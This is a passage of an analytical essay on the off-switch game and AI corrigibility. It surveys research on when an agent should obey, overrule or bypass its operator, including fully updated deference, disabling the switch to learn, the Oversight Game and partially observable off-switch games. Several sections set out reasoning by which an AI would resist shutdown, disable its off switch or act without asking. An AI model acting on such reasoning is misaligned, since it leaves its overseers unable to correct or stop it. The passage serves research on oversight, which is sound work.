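For example, suppose Harriet needs a room every week and orders either a quiet hotel or a central one. The same hotel is always worth 20 more to her, but Robbie does not know which at first. If her noise is 20, she orders the right one 73 per cent of the time. Robbie's best policy is to book the hotel she has ordered more often, counting the current order, so in the first week he obeys. By the ninth week he books the right hotel 93 per cent of the time, which is worth 4.1 more per booking than obeying her. He overrules 26 per cent of her orders that week, and is right about nine times in ten when he does. In the long run his advantage over obeying approaches 5.4 per booking, and he obeys only when her order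 is correct.

Milli and colleagues prove the general version. The best agent acts on the posterior mean of θ, the average of all the sets of weights it still considers possible. On average it never does worse than a blindly obedient agent, since following the order is always one of its options. It obeys every order if and only if the operator is rational. A rational operator's order is the best action under every set of weights that fits her orders so far, so it is also the best under their average.

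An agent can eventually improve more on the orders of a more erratic operator, but it learns less from those orders. If Harriet's noise were 40, Robbie's eventual advantage would be 7.6 instead of 5.4, but it would have reached only 3.1 by the ninth week.

### How the agent infers her preferences

Calculating a posterior mean can take a great deal of computation in a complex environment. Maximum likelihood takes less. It picks the weights that make the operator's orders most probable and ignores any prior belief about them. Milli and colleagues show that it also makes the agent more obedient at the start. The maximum-likelihood agent will follow the operator's first order if at least one agent that acts on inferred weights would. An agent that uses the posterior mean may refuse a first order that the maximum-likelihood agent would follow, because its prior can outweigh the evidence of one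 order.

After a single order, scaling up the weights can always make the order more probable, so no set of weights is the most probable. The paper therefore caps the size of the weights at some very large value. The agent then follows the first order exactly when the order is undominated, meaning some set of weights would make it the best action.

The paper's example of a dominated order has three actions, with feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever the weights on the two features, the first or the third action scores at least as well as the middle one. The agent therefore never obeys an order to take the middle action, whichever method of inference it uses. If the middle action is to do nothing, the agent will never obey an order to stop, even though it is not especially confident about her preferences, because no preferences in its model would make stopping the single best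 choice.

Maximum likelihood has another advantage when the agent misjudges how noisy the operator is. The error scales all the agent's inferred weights by the same factor, so its choices don't change, just as Robbie's didn't when he learned the stakes only from Harriet's choices. The posterior-mean agent's choices can change, because its prior already specifies how large the weights are likely to be. If it thinks the operator is noisier than she is, it relies more on the prior and less on her orders. Milli and colleagues conclude that the theoretically optimal policy may be the wrong one to use, because an approximation can be more robust to errors in the model.

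### When the agent's model leaves something out

The paper's simulations use ten actions, ten features and a β of 2, with the weights and features drawn from standard normal distributions. Milli and colleagues give the maximum-likelihood agent either too many features or too few.

An agent whose model includes irrelevant extra features is more obedient than it would be with the correct model. Its autonomy advantage is still positive and eventually reaches the maximum. An agent whose model is missing features is less obedient than it should be, and its advantage can become negative, which means the operator would have been better off with a blindly obedient agent.

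Each feature gives the agent another way to make sense of an order. Suppose Harriet chooses hotels that accept her dog, but Robbie's model covers only price and noise. When she orders an expensive, noisy hotel that takes dogs, he sees a mistake and books a cheap, quiet one. More orders will not help him, because he has no weight to adjust for dogs. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) calls this persistent misalignment, in which the agent's probability of choosing badly stays above zero indefinitely. The practical lesson of the simulations is to give the agent too many features rather than too few.

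Milli and colleagues also propose a test that an agent can run on its own model. The agent obeys the first B orders and, for each one, works out whether a maximum-likelihood agent that had seen only that order would have followed it. If the model is right, the answer should nearly always be yes, because dominated orders should be rare. If the share of yes answers falls below 1 − ε, where ε is small, the agent concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts deciding for itself. With a trial period of ten orders, the agent did better than one that skipped the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were missing.

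If Robbie's model covered only price, the test would soon reveal the omission. Whatever weight the model put on price, only the cheapest or the most expensive of ten hotels could be best, and a Harriet who cares about other things would often order one of the eight in between. But the test detects only large omissions. When nine features describe ten actions, each action is the best under some set of weights, barring coincidences. Every order is then undominated, so an agent that lacks just one of the ten features always passes, even if that feature is the most important to the operator.

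### Overruling the operator for her own good

The argument for overruling starts from ordinary orders that nobody would want a robot to carry out. Scientific American's *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"* describes a distracted owner who tells a household robot to run the garbage disposal with spoons and knives stuck in it, and a car told to back up while the dog is asleep behind it. Obedience would serve neither owner. Harriet, too, loses 4.1 a week if Robbie follows orders that her own past choices show to be slips. An agent can also allow for its own fallibility by widening its belief about U and overruling her only when that still looks better for her. Forbidding overruling altogether would mean insisting on results that are worse for her by the best available estimate.

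The argument for deferring is that this estimate comes from the system whose reliability is in question. Robbie uses his own model to calculate that nine in ten of his refusals are right, so if the model leaves out the dog, the calculation does too. Carey's faulty system used the same kind of reasoning before it disobeyed. Even an agent that knows it may be flawed can misjudge how flawed it is, and an off switch is meant to work in that case too.

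We can put rough numbers on the dispute. When Harriet's noise is 100 and Robbie's beliefs are correct, booking the hotel without asking is worth 2.7 more than waiting. Suppose there is a probability p that his beliefs are wrong in a way that makes bypassing her cost 200. He serves her better by bypassing her only if

(1 − p) × 2.7 > p × 200

which requires p to be below about 1.3 per cent. A Robbie who knew p could do this sum himself and would wait when he should. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can trust his value for p. A designer who cannot show that it is below 1.3 per cent has good reason to make him wait, whatever he calculates.

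The everyday examples support resisting shutdown less than they seem to. A car that refuses to back over the dog stays where it is, and its owner can still switch it off. An agent that disables its off switch leaves its operator unable to correct later mistakes by switching it off, so the possible loss extends well beyond the current action. Someone can, without contradiction, want a robot to refuse dangerous orders but never interfere with its off switch.

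The two wishes conflict when stopping is itself dangerous, as it would be for a car in fast traffic with only a toddler aboard. A mistaken press could then lose 200, and the same calculation would favour the agent. Designers can deal with some of these cases in advance by limiting who can reach the switch or by making the car pull over before it shuts down. Milli and colleagues want agents that eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but that err on the side of obedience for now, because the agents' models of people will almost certainly be wrong.

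### A game about when to ask

If overruling is sometimes right and sometimes dangerous, a designer might try to arrange the payoffs so that the agent gains from acting alone only when this does the human no harm. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, work out conditions under which this holds. They leave a trained agent unchanged and add a layer that decides when to consult a human. At each step the agent proposes an action. The layer then either plays (goes ahead) or asks, and at the same moment the human either trusts the agent or oversees it.

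| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | the proposal goes ahead | the proposal goes ahead |
| Agent asks | the proposal goes ahead | the human can approve it, replace it or shut the agent down |

In Overman and Bayati's game, the human cannot stop an agent that plays instead of asking. They leave out that power to isolate the agent's own reasons for asking. The off-switch game is a special case of their game, with one decision and a human who always oversees. In the larger game, the agent does not need to be unsure of the human's preferences, and the human's attention is limited.

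Their main theorem applies to what game theorists call a Markov potential game. In such a game, a single function Φ tracks both players' incentives: when either player alone changes its policy, the resulting change in its own expected payoff equals the change in Φ. It follows that

agent's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the human's policy

human's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the agent's policy

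The theorem also needs an "ask-burden" condition, under which the last term does not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing. This means the human gets no separate benefit from being asked.

Under these conditions, if the agent does at least as well by playing as by asking in some state, then the human does at least as well too. This is because switching to playing does not change the human's policy, so any gain for the agent must come from a rise in Φ. The human's value changes by the same rise in Φ plus a change in the last term, and neither is negative.

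How much this guarantees depends on how hard the conditions are to meet. The simplest way to meet them is to give both players the same reward, but then the theorem establishes only that what is good for one is good for the other. Overman and Bayati also describe an arrangement in which the players' rewards differ and overseeing always means shutdown, which requires the proposed action to be worth at least as much to the human as to the agent. Robbie would break this requirement if his reward for a booking were 10 when the booking was worth −20 to Harriet, and people want an off switch for cases like this. Overman and Bayati reasonably treat the conditions as specifications for a designer to meet, but meeting them already solves much of the alignment problem.

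They also prove a weaker result for rewards that are only roughly shared. If each player's reward differs from a common one by at most κ per step, and the agent benefits from switching to playing, the switch can reduce the human's value by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount rate. This bound can be very loose. In one of their experiments, κ is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, so the bound is 200, while the penalty for a safety violation is only 50.

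That experiment is a variant of a test on a 10 × 12 grid called Lavaland. Overman and Bayati trained an agent to reach a goal, then placed lava at three points on its usual route. The simulated human could recognise danger but did not know the way, and corrected the agent by picking a safe move at random. Both players learned from a shared reward that subtracted 50 for a violation and 0.1 each time the agent asked or the human oversaw. The violation rate fell from about 15 per cent to zero, while the rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50 to 28 per cent. In the variant, the penalty for overseeing was ten times the penalty for asking. The agent then asked at about 40 per cent of steps and the human oversaw at about 32 per cent, still with no violations.

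The main experiment uses 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant works with tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user hosting a party from 8 p.m. asks the assistant to give smart-lock access to everyone invited by email. The assistant could misread the guest list, or leave the access open indefinitely because the user gave no end time. With the rewards the authors chose, asking only at these two points is worth about 21, never asking is worth −32, and asking at every step is worth about −18.

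Overman and Bayati fine-tuned two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent and one as the human. They trained them on 114 of the scenarios and tested them on the other 30. Over ten training runs, the average test reward rose from about −20 to 8.4.

| | Agent asks | "Human" oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps | 3.9% | 2.7% |

At the start of training, both models chose oversight at about 85 per cent of risky steps, but also at 40 to 50 per cent of safe ones. Training therefore did more to remove needless questions than to add necessary ones.

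The overseer in these scenarios never makes a mistake, because the setup guarantees that the next step is safe whenever the agent asks and the other model oversees. The human in Lavaland is a poor guide but also always recognises lava. The experiments therefore test whether an agent can learn when to consult a reliable overseer, but not whether it would keep consulting one who makes mistakes.

The payoffs suggest that consulting the overseer is often better than going ahead alone. At the first risky point in the smart-lock scenario, going ahead alone has an expected penalty of 32, while the penalties for asking and overseeing total 6. If we ignore needless refusals, consulting the overseer would be better even if she missed four out of five mistakes. But this calculation depends on the agent recognising the step as risky, which it learned to do from penalties that the designers had attached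 to such steps. If it mistakes a dangerous step for a safe one, it goes ahead without asking, and the game's rules don't let the overseer intervene.

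## Does the incentive to defer last as the agent learns more?

Robbie tolerates a very noisy Harriet because he knows little about what she wants, but he can learn more. Suppose each similar trip she has taken gives him an estimate of what the hotel is worth to her, with a normal error whose standard deviation is 30, and the estimates keep averaging 10. The mean of his belief, μ, then stays at 10 while its standard deviation, σ, shrinks. The noise limit, σ²/(2|μ|), shrinks faster than σ because it is proportional to σ².

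| Estimates seen | Spread of his belief (σ) | Largest β at which he waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.9 | 41.7 |
| 1 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| 2 | 17.1 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.4 |

If Harriet's β is 20, Robbie still asks her after one estimate but not after two, even though she has become no more erratic. With enough estimates, the limit on β approaches 0, and Robbie comes to behave like the agent that is already certain, which never waits for a fallible operator. If the estimates are sound, Harriet loses nothing on average, because by then Robbie judges hotels more reliably than she decides whether to switch him off. The worry is about an agent whose learning leads it to a wrong conclusion, and about how it acts before reaching that conclusion.

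### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 paper on corrigibility, describes this worry in *Problem of fully updated deference*, on the website Arbital. He argues against the hope that an AI system unsure of its own goal will let people shut it down because they know something about the goal that it does not. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) retells the argument using office supplies as an example, and the version below adds some illustrative values.

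1. The AI thinks that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, all equally likely, and that they would pursue the right goal if left to themselves. It starts on blue paperclips.
2. A programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI infers that blue paperclips are wrong and that the other two goals are equally likely.
3. Let full success at the right goal be worth 100, success at a wrong one 0, and whatever people would achieve without the AI 60. Picking one of the two remaining goals is worth 50, and so is splitting the effort between them. Shutdown is worth 60, so the AI accepts it.
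4. But the AI could also avoid shutdown, find out which goal is right, and then pursue it. That is worth 100 minus the cost of finding out, which beats shutdown unless the cost exceeds 40.
5. The AI can foresee all this, so it resists shutdown now, while it is still unsure.

Without the option to learn in step 4, wide uncertainty makes shutdown easy for the AI to accept. If n goals remain, a guess is worth only 100/n, so shutdown is better whenever people left to themselves would do better than that. If the AI can learn, people would have to do better than 100 minus the value lost by learning, however many goals remain. Uncertainty then favours shutdown only to the extent that it increases this loss.

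Yudkowsky supports step 5 with a fact about Bayesian reasoning. Someone who updates by Bayes' rule cannot expect her opinion to move in a particular direction, because if she did, she would already have changed it. If programmers can predict that the AI will end up wanting to run things without them, a capable AI can predict it too, and will act on that prediction from the start. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a similar theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under his conditions, an agent will reliably prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it predicts will happen when the button is left unpressed. The paper adds that many agents plausibly think they can do more good by staying switched on.

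Yudkowsky argues that making the AI believe it cannot learn any more would not remove step 4. The AI accepts shutdown in step 3 only because it believes that people pursue whatever goal is right, and if they do, it can discover the goal by watching them. If people would instead do the same thing whichever goal was right, and serve all the remaining goals fairly well, the AI could probably find something that served all of them better. If its uncertainty has nothing to do with people, it has no reason to defer to them. It will gather what evidence it can and then maximise the average of the remaining goals, as if that average had always been its fixed goal.

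A reader's comment on *Problem of fully updated deference* objects that the value of shutdown is set too low. After shutting the AI down, people would almost certainly use another one, quite possibly an improved version of the first, so shutdown might be worth nearly 100. This is a good point if the AI's method of working out what people want is sound. But the AI uses that same method to score its successor. If the method is faulty, which is the case people want the switch for, a corrected successor will pursue something the AI scores poorly, and the AI will resist being shut down.

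### Disabling the switch in order to learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede a version of step 4 for their own game, where an agent with another source of information about U may do better to disable the switch, learn, and then decide. With accurate travel diaries, this plan only tied with waiting when Harriet was rational, but it does better than waiting when she makes mistakes.

Suppose Robbie's belief about what the hotel is worth to Harriet runs from −40 to 60, and she gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, whatever its worth. Waiting for her answer is worth 18 − 26 × 0.1 = 15.4. If 5 per cent of the time the diaries mislead him about whether she would like a hotel, then disabling the switch, reading them and deciding for himself is worth 18 − 26 × 0.05 = 16.7, so he disables it. If they misled him 20 per cent of the time, that plan would be worth only 12.8 and he would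 wait. When he can use only one of the two sources, he chooses the more accurate one.

Robbie has to disable the switch only if Harriet might press it before he has finished reading the diaries. If she lets him read first, he can use both the diaries and her answer, but what he reads changes how much her answer matters. The last column below assumes that the diaries indicate she would like the hotel, and that her errors are independent of errors in the diaries.

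| How often the diaries mislead him | Value of disabling the switch, reading and deciding | Largest error rate of Harriet's at which he still asks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 10 | 31% |
| 20% | 12.8 | 10% |
| 5% | 16.7 | 2.3% |
| 1% | 17.7 | 0.4% |
| never | 18 | 0% |

Suppose the diary entries Robbie reads are misleading 5 per cent of the time and Harriet errs 10 per cent of the time. After a favourable entry, Robbie books without asking her. He lets her decide only after an unfavourable entry, when he would otherwise drop the booking, and he gains almost nothing by asking.

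### Russell's reply and the dispute about the prior

Astral Codex Ten also published an exchange in which Russell's main reply to Yudkowsky is that the argument assumes a bad prior. In an assistance game, the agent starts with a weak prior over what people want and gradually converges. It can end up certain that they want paperclips only if its designers gave every other possibility a probability of zero. If the prior includes the truth, an agent that has learned everything it can will know, or nearly know, what people want. It may then have no reason to defer, but the operator would be wrong to press the off switch.

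Russell adds that if the prior excludes the true utility function but includes one that differs from it by 0.1 per cent, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. This is right if the difference is measured by how much value people lose. But Skalse and Abate's results suggest that small errors in an agent's assumptions can lead to large losses of value.

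Russell also argues that "do nothing, keep observing" is an action the agent can propose like any other. If observing could do harm, for instance by using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks, the agent has a reason to ask first. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he sees no problem.

Russell is right that the agent has a reason to ask once it takes seriously the harm that could come of having no off switch, but an agent that trusts its own learning expects little such harm. The formula for Δ shows why. The plan at issue is to observe with the switch disabled and then do whatever the operator turns out to want. If Robbie trusts the diaries completely, he thinks this plan is worth U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, so it can't end badly whatever she wants. His Δ for the plan is therefore 0 if she is rational, as it was when he believed the hotel was worth between 0 and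 100, and negative if she might stop the plan by mistake.

Yudkowsky answers that an agent stops exploring before it is certain, once further evidence is no longer worth gathering, and then maximises the average of the remaining possibilities. He worries that under any learning rule anyone now knows how to state, this average would be far from what people value. He wrote in 2017 that critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for such a rule. A correct rule would produce an AI that people could safely leave to act alone, but it still would not let them switch it off, or let its programmers add a line of code they had left out.

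Astral Codex Ten suggests that the two men disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct. That seems accurate. Carey's sign error and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem show that an agent can hold such a model and that observing behaviour alone will not correct it. They do not show that every prior designers could write down would end far from human values, and Yudkowsky assumes this without proving it. His argument establishes only that uncertainty gives no lasting protection against a bad prior, though it may still protect for a while. In the office-supplies example, the AI accepts shutdown if learning would reduce its payoff by more than 40, as it might if people stopped answering honestly once the AI had defied them.

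A commenter quoted in *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* agrees that uncertainty about utility matters only while there is information left to gain, but does not find fully updated deference a very compelling problem. That view makes sense under Russell's assumptions. Someone who doubts the prior will want an agent that doubts it too, and Yudkowsky explains why such an agent is hard to build. An ordinary agent that learns its programmers distrust its conclusions treats their distrust as more evidence, updates on it, and trusts the result. Yudkowsky wants an agent that, even after taking their distrust into account, expects to reach the wrong answer unless it shuts down. He compares its position to Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. Some decision theories can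 represent that situation, but nobody has used the similarity to design such an agent.

### When an agent would rather not know

In the cases so far, the agent resists the operator in order to learn. Good's theorem requires that an agent maximise expected utility and be certain to update correctly. The first half of Neth's paper concerns agents that fail at least one of these conditions and so might decline to learn at all.

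Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, a rival to expected utility, lets an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. Neth refers to an example of hers without working through any numbers, but we can do so with the hotel example. Suppose Robbie values an option by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of getting at least that much. The hotel is worth 60 or −10 to Harriet, with equal probability. She rejects every bad booking and half of the good ones.

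- Booking at once is worth −10 + 0.5² × 70 = 7.5 to him.
- If he hears a "no", the chance that she would like the hotel falls to one third. Booking is then worth −10 + (1/3)² × 70 = −2.2, so he would drop it.
- If he listens first, he therefore ends up with 60 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which is worth 0.25² × 60 = 3.75.

He would rather book without hearing her. Listening exposes him to a misleading "no", and he knows that he would act on it.

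An expected-utility maximiser would not defer to this Harriet either, because booking would be worth 25 to it and leaving the decision to her only 15. An agent therefore need not be risk-averse to bypass its operator. Unlike the risk-averse agent, the maximiser would be willing to listen to Harriet, because it could hear the "no" and book anyway.

When Harriet's decision is final, an agent with this kind of risk aversion has a reason to act without asking only if an expected-utility maximiser with the same beliefs would have one too. Deferring replaces some of the gains and losses from acting with 0, which narrows the range of outcomes. If its average is also at least as high, a risk-averse agent likes it at least as much as acting. Risk aversion can, however, make an agent switch itself off. Suppose a hotel is worth 30 with a probability of 10 per cent and −10 otherwise, and Harriet allows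 all the good bookings and one in ten of the bad. Deferring has an expected value of 2.1, but the risk-weighted Robbie values it at −1.4 and drops the booking. This makes him less useful to Harriet but leaves her in control.

Neth's other alternative is an agent that uses ranges of probability instead of single values. Suppose the hotel is worth 60 or −40, with equal probability, and Robbie judges each option by its worst expected value over all the probabilities he considers possible. Booking is worth 10. Harriet's answer reaches him over a line that could be anything from always right to always reversed. After either answer, the probability that she wants the hotel could be anything from 0 to 1, so booking has a worst case of −40 and he drops it. Listening would therefore leave him with 0, so he prefers to book without hearing her answer. If he knew that the line was right at least 60 per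 cent of the time, he would be willing to let her answer decide. Here too, his refusal to listen depends on doubt about the signal as well as on an unusual decision theory.

An agent may also doubt that it will update properly. Even approximate conditionalising is NP-hard, like the travelling salesperson problem, and Neth adds that an advanced agent will realise that it is a physical system whose reasoning can go wrong. In his version of the hotel example, the value lies between −10 and 90, and booking without listening is worth 40. Suppose Robbie fears that he will reverse a rational Harriet's answer with probability η. Listening is then worth 40.5 − 41η, the same formula as when her answers may be misleading, so he books without listening once η exceeds about 1.2 per cent. Designers can avoid the problem by making her decision take effect without passing through Robbie's reasoning, as in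 the original game.

The theorem's requirement that learning be free is harder to avoid. Neth points out that Robbie's question might itself change what Harriet wants. An agent that serves her preferences might even have an incentive to make them easier to satisfy, and an off switch would not prevent that. He lists other cases in which the theorem can fail, such as when the facts are correlated with the agent's choice or when the possible pieces of evidence are not mutually exclusive.

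### When the answer may mislead

Neth's second reason applies even to agents that maximize expected utility. Robbie, the agent in his example, meets every condition of Good's theorem but still refuses to defer once more than about 1.2 per cent of the operator's answers are misleading. Neth explains that deferring differs from learning because Robbie gives up the option of hearing a "no" and booking anyway. If 2 per cent of the answers are misleading, deferring is worth 39.7. Listening and then choosing is worth 40, the same as booking at once, because Robbie would book whatever the operator said. Neth calls an agent's willingness to listen "cold comfort" when it can still ignore the answer.

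Neth answers the complaint that his error rate is too pessimistic by pointing out that a more confident agent would stop deferring at an even lower rate. If Robbie's belief ran from −1 to 99, he would stop deferring when about one answer in ten thousand was misleading. Neth also doesn't think designers can solve the problem by building an agent that ignores the possibility of misleading answers. Such an agent would do badly at tasks that need an accurate model of people, such as the negotiating game Diplomacy, so people probably wouldn't give it important work.

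Neth then considers a higher-stakes scenario from Russell, in which an AI system has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the system is confident in the plan and slightly doubtful of the answer it would get, it may go ahead without asking. The example implies a worse problem than Neth describes, because if the operator's error rate is fixed, multiplying every possible gain and loss by a million leaves the highest error rate that Robbie tolerates at 1.2 per cent. Robbie is therefore no more willing to ask about the sky than about a hotel, unless he thinks that the worst outcomes are proportionally worse or that people answer more carefully when more is at stake. For a noisily rational operator, however, the largest β that Robbie tolerates grows in proportion to the stakes.

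Neth grants that an agent in this position acts rationally by its own standards, and that its choice looks acceptable to others if its prior is reasonable. He again objects that the prior may be unreasonable. In Yudkowsky's argument, the prospect of learning elsewhere is enough to make the agent resist, even if the operator makes no mistakes. Neth's objection does not depend on learning, but learning strengthens it, because each piece of evidence that increases the agent's confidence lowers the rate of misleading answers at which it stops deferring.

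Neth ends with a dilemma for anyone who hopes to prove that AI systems will defer. A proof that relies on strong assumptions may not apply to real systems, while weak assumptions apply widely but prove little. He allows that some set of assumptions in between may prove something useful and still apply to real systems. The noise limit σ²/(2|μ|) is a candidate, since it guarantees deference to a certain kind of fallible operator. To use it, a designer has to know how noisy the operator is and what the agent will believe when it decides, which is hard to predict while the agent is still learning.

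Recent papers tend to include these conditions in their claims. In their December 2025 follow-up, Benavoli and colleagues extend their model to explicit shutdown commands, which the agent can block or bring about itself, and they name uncertainty as a requirement of AI safety in the paper's title. *The Veto Variable* argues that agents gain from weakening human oversight, but limits this claim to agents that hold their objective as "settled". For a settled agent, the expected loss from oversight is the probability of an override times the loss if one occurs. When Robbie was certain that the hotel was worth 10 and expected a mistaken press one time in a hundred, this expected loss was 0.1. The paper accepts that an agent unsure of its objective does better to defer, provided that its uncertainty is well calibrated and the human is rational enough.

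The paper's definition of "settled" covers competence as well as goals. An agent may have learned everything it can about what the operator wants and still doubt that its plan will achieve that. If the operator might see a flaw that the agent has missed, her pressing the switch still gives the agent information about the plan.

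## What changes when the operator knows less than the agent, or oversees several agents?

An operator may see a flaw in a plan that the agent has missed, but the agent may also know something she does not. The original off-switch game leaves out the second possibility, because Harriet always knows exactly what a proposal is worth to her. An agent that computes faster and has more sensors than its operator will often know more about the situation, and these are the agents people most want to be able to switch off. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) analyse the case where each side has only partial information. They assume that the operator reasons perfectly and wants the same outcome as the agent, and find that the agent sometimes serves her best by acting without asking.

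### Who sees what

The game starts by picking a state at random. The state determines everything relevant to the value of the action, including what the operator wants. The operator and the agent then each receive an observation that depends on the state. The agent uses only its own observation to decide whether to act, wait or switch itself off. If it waits, the operator uses only hers to decide whether to allow or stop the action. Both receive the same payoff, which is the value of the action in that state if it goes ahead and 0 otherwise. The general model also lets the value of not acting vary. Waiting carries no penalty, there is one round, and both players know the rules and the probability of each state.

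A policy is a rule that gives a player's move for every observation the player might receive. An optimal policy pair is a policy for the agent and one for the operator that together have the highest expected payoff of any pair. The two players would choose such a pair if they could agree on their policies beforehand.

### An agent that runs the code without asking

In the paper's main example, Harriet wants Robbie to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. Robbie has some code that is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0, and only he knows which. Modern code crashes version 1.0, while legacy code merely fails on version 2.0. The table shows the value of running the code in each case.

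| Harriet's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose Robbie always waits. On version 1.0, Harriet expects running the code to be worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she presses the switch. On version 2.0, she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she lets it run. The code then runs only in the two cases in the bottom row, and the average payoff across all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

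Now suppose Robbie runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern, while Harriet keeps to the same rule. The code then runs in every case except the one that crashes her computer, and the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the only optimal policy pair, so always waiting is not optimal, even though Harriet is perfectly rational.

Robbie's incentive to defer, Δ, depends on what he sees. With modern code, acting is worth 0 on average and waiting is worth 2.5, so Δ is 2.5. With legacy code, acting is worth 1. Waiting is worth −0.5, because Harriet would stop the code on the system where it works and allow it on the system where it fails, so Δ is −1.5. Her rule is sensible given what she knows. She cannot tell the two kinds of code apart, and the stakes are larger with modern code, so she applies the rule that suits modern code to both.

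Garber and colleagues suggest viewing deference in such examples as implicit communication. When Robbie asks Harriet about the code, she can work out that it is modern. But in this example she would give the same answers without this inference, so Robbie runs legacy code himself only because her answer would be wrong. The paper also considers an operator who ignores what she could infer from being asked, and finds that changes in information can have the same surprising effects on deference.

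### Ignorance that looks like bad judgement

When Robbie holds legacy code, Harriet gets every decision wrong, so she behaves like the utility-minimising player in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*. Again, Δ does not depend on why she makes the errors.

The hotel example shows how closely ignorance can resemble a bias. Suppose the original range of −40 to 60 is what the booking could be worth to Harriet at the listed price. Robbie has found a discount worth d to her, and she has no idea that it exists. She presses the switch whenever the booking would be bad at the listed price, so she stops some bookings that the discount has made worthwhile. Booking at once is worth 10 + d, and waiting is worth 0.6 × (30 + d), so

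Δ = 8 − 0.4d

| Discount d | Δ if she does not know of it | Δ if Robbie tells her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 2 |
| 30 | −4 | 0.5 |

If the discount d is more than 20, Robbie books without asking Harriet. If she doesn't know about the discount, she presses the off switch in the same cases as she would if she knew about it but was nervous and rejected every booking worth less than d to her. Robbie cannot tell from her presses which is true, and in a game without messages he has no reason to find out, since Δ is the same either way.

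The difference between ignorance and poor judgement matters once the agent can talk to Harriet. Telling an ignorant but rational Harriet about the discount corrects her decisions, so Δ can then never be negative, but telling the nervous Harriet changes nothing. An agent can therefore share what it knows both to test whether its operator is ignorant or has poor judgement and to remedy the ignorance. An agent that bypasses its operator because she lacks some fact should be able to explain why it did not tell her.

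It may have no good answer, because the fact may be wrong. Suppose Robbie is convinced there is a discount of 30, but there isn't. He calculates a Δ of −4 and books without asking, when asking would have been worth 8 more to her. If he had told her about the discount, she could have checked the price. An agent with a lot of private information can dismiss almost any press of the off switch as the decision of someone who doesn't know what it knows. Overman and Bayati call the partially observable result directly relevant to oversight where there are gaps in capability, and an overseer with such a gap would find the agent's explanations especially hard to check.

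### More information, and sometimes less deference

In two extreme cases, the better-informed party can make every decision. If the agent's observation adds nothing to what the operator's already reveals about the state, some optimal policy pair has the agent always wait. This generalises the theorem for a rational operator, since she need not know the whole state, or even what the agent saw. If the operator's observation adds nothing to the agent's, some optimal pair has the agent never wait.

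Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues prove that better information never lowers the shared payoff in optimal play. One set of observations is more informative than another if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. The players may share a random draw, but the noise must not depend on both players' observations together. Otherwise it could give a player new information, for instance by replacing what Harriet sees with a signal of whether her observation matches Robbie's, which might be exactly what she needs to know. With this restriction, the converse also holds, so an arrangement that is at least as good in every such game must also be more informative. The result is a two-player counterpart of Good's theorem about free information.

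The same is true of free messages sent before anyone moves. Giving a player more possible messages never lowers the optimal payoff, because the players can ignore the new ones. In the file example, if Robbie can say "legacy" or "modern", the payoff rises from 1.75 to the maximum of 2, and he can always wait. If Harriet can tell him which version she has, the payoff is also 2, but he never needs to ask.

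Giving the operator more information doesn't always make the agent defer more. In a variant of the file example, the operator's system is equally likely to be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and Robbie sees whether the code is type A or type B.

| Harriet's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If Harriet sees only the first digit of the version number, she stops the code on both older versions, and Robbie waits whichever code he has. The average payoff is 1. (The paper's appendix gives 2/3, but its main text has the correct figure.) If she sees the full number, she now allows the code on version 1.1, which is right for code B and wrong for code A. Robbie still waits with code B but runs code A without asking, and the average payoff rises to 4/3.

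Giving the agent less information can also backfire. In another example, Robbie can try to fix all the bugs in Harriet's program, at the risk of adding new ones. If she is a novice, the attempt is worth 2, 3 or 4 to her when there are few, some or many bugs. If she is an expert, it is worth −4, −1 or 2. Robbie sees the number of bugs, and Harriet knows only her own skill. He waits when there are few or some, and acts when there are many, because then the repair helps any programmer. If he can no longer tell "some" from "many", he acts in both cases, because acting is then worth 2 on average and waiting 1.75. What he gains by acting when there are many bugs outweighs what he loses by not waiting when there are some.

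### Why a few words can be worse for deference than none

Limited communication is the most surprising case, because the operator learns from the agent's message only what the agent already knows. In the example below, adapted from Garber and colleagues, Robbie sees a letter, Harriet sees a number, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

| Harriet sees | Robbie sees A | Robbie sees B | Robbie sees C |
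|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With no messages, the best plan is for Robbie always to wait and for Harriet to allow the action only when she sees 4. The average payoff is then 30/12 = 2.5.

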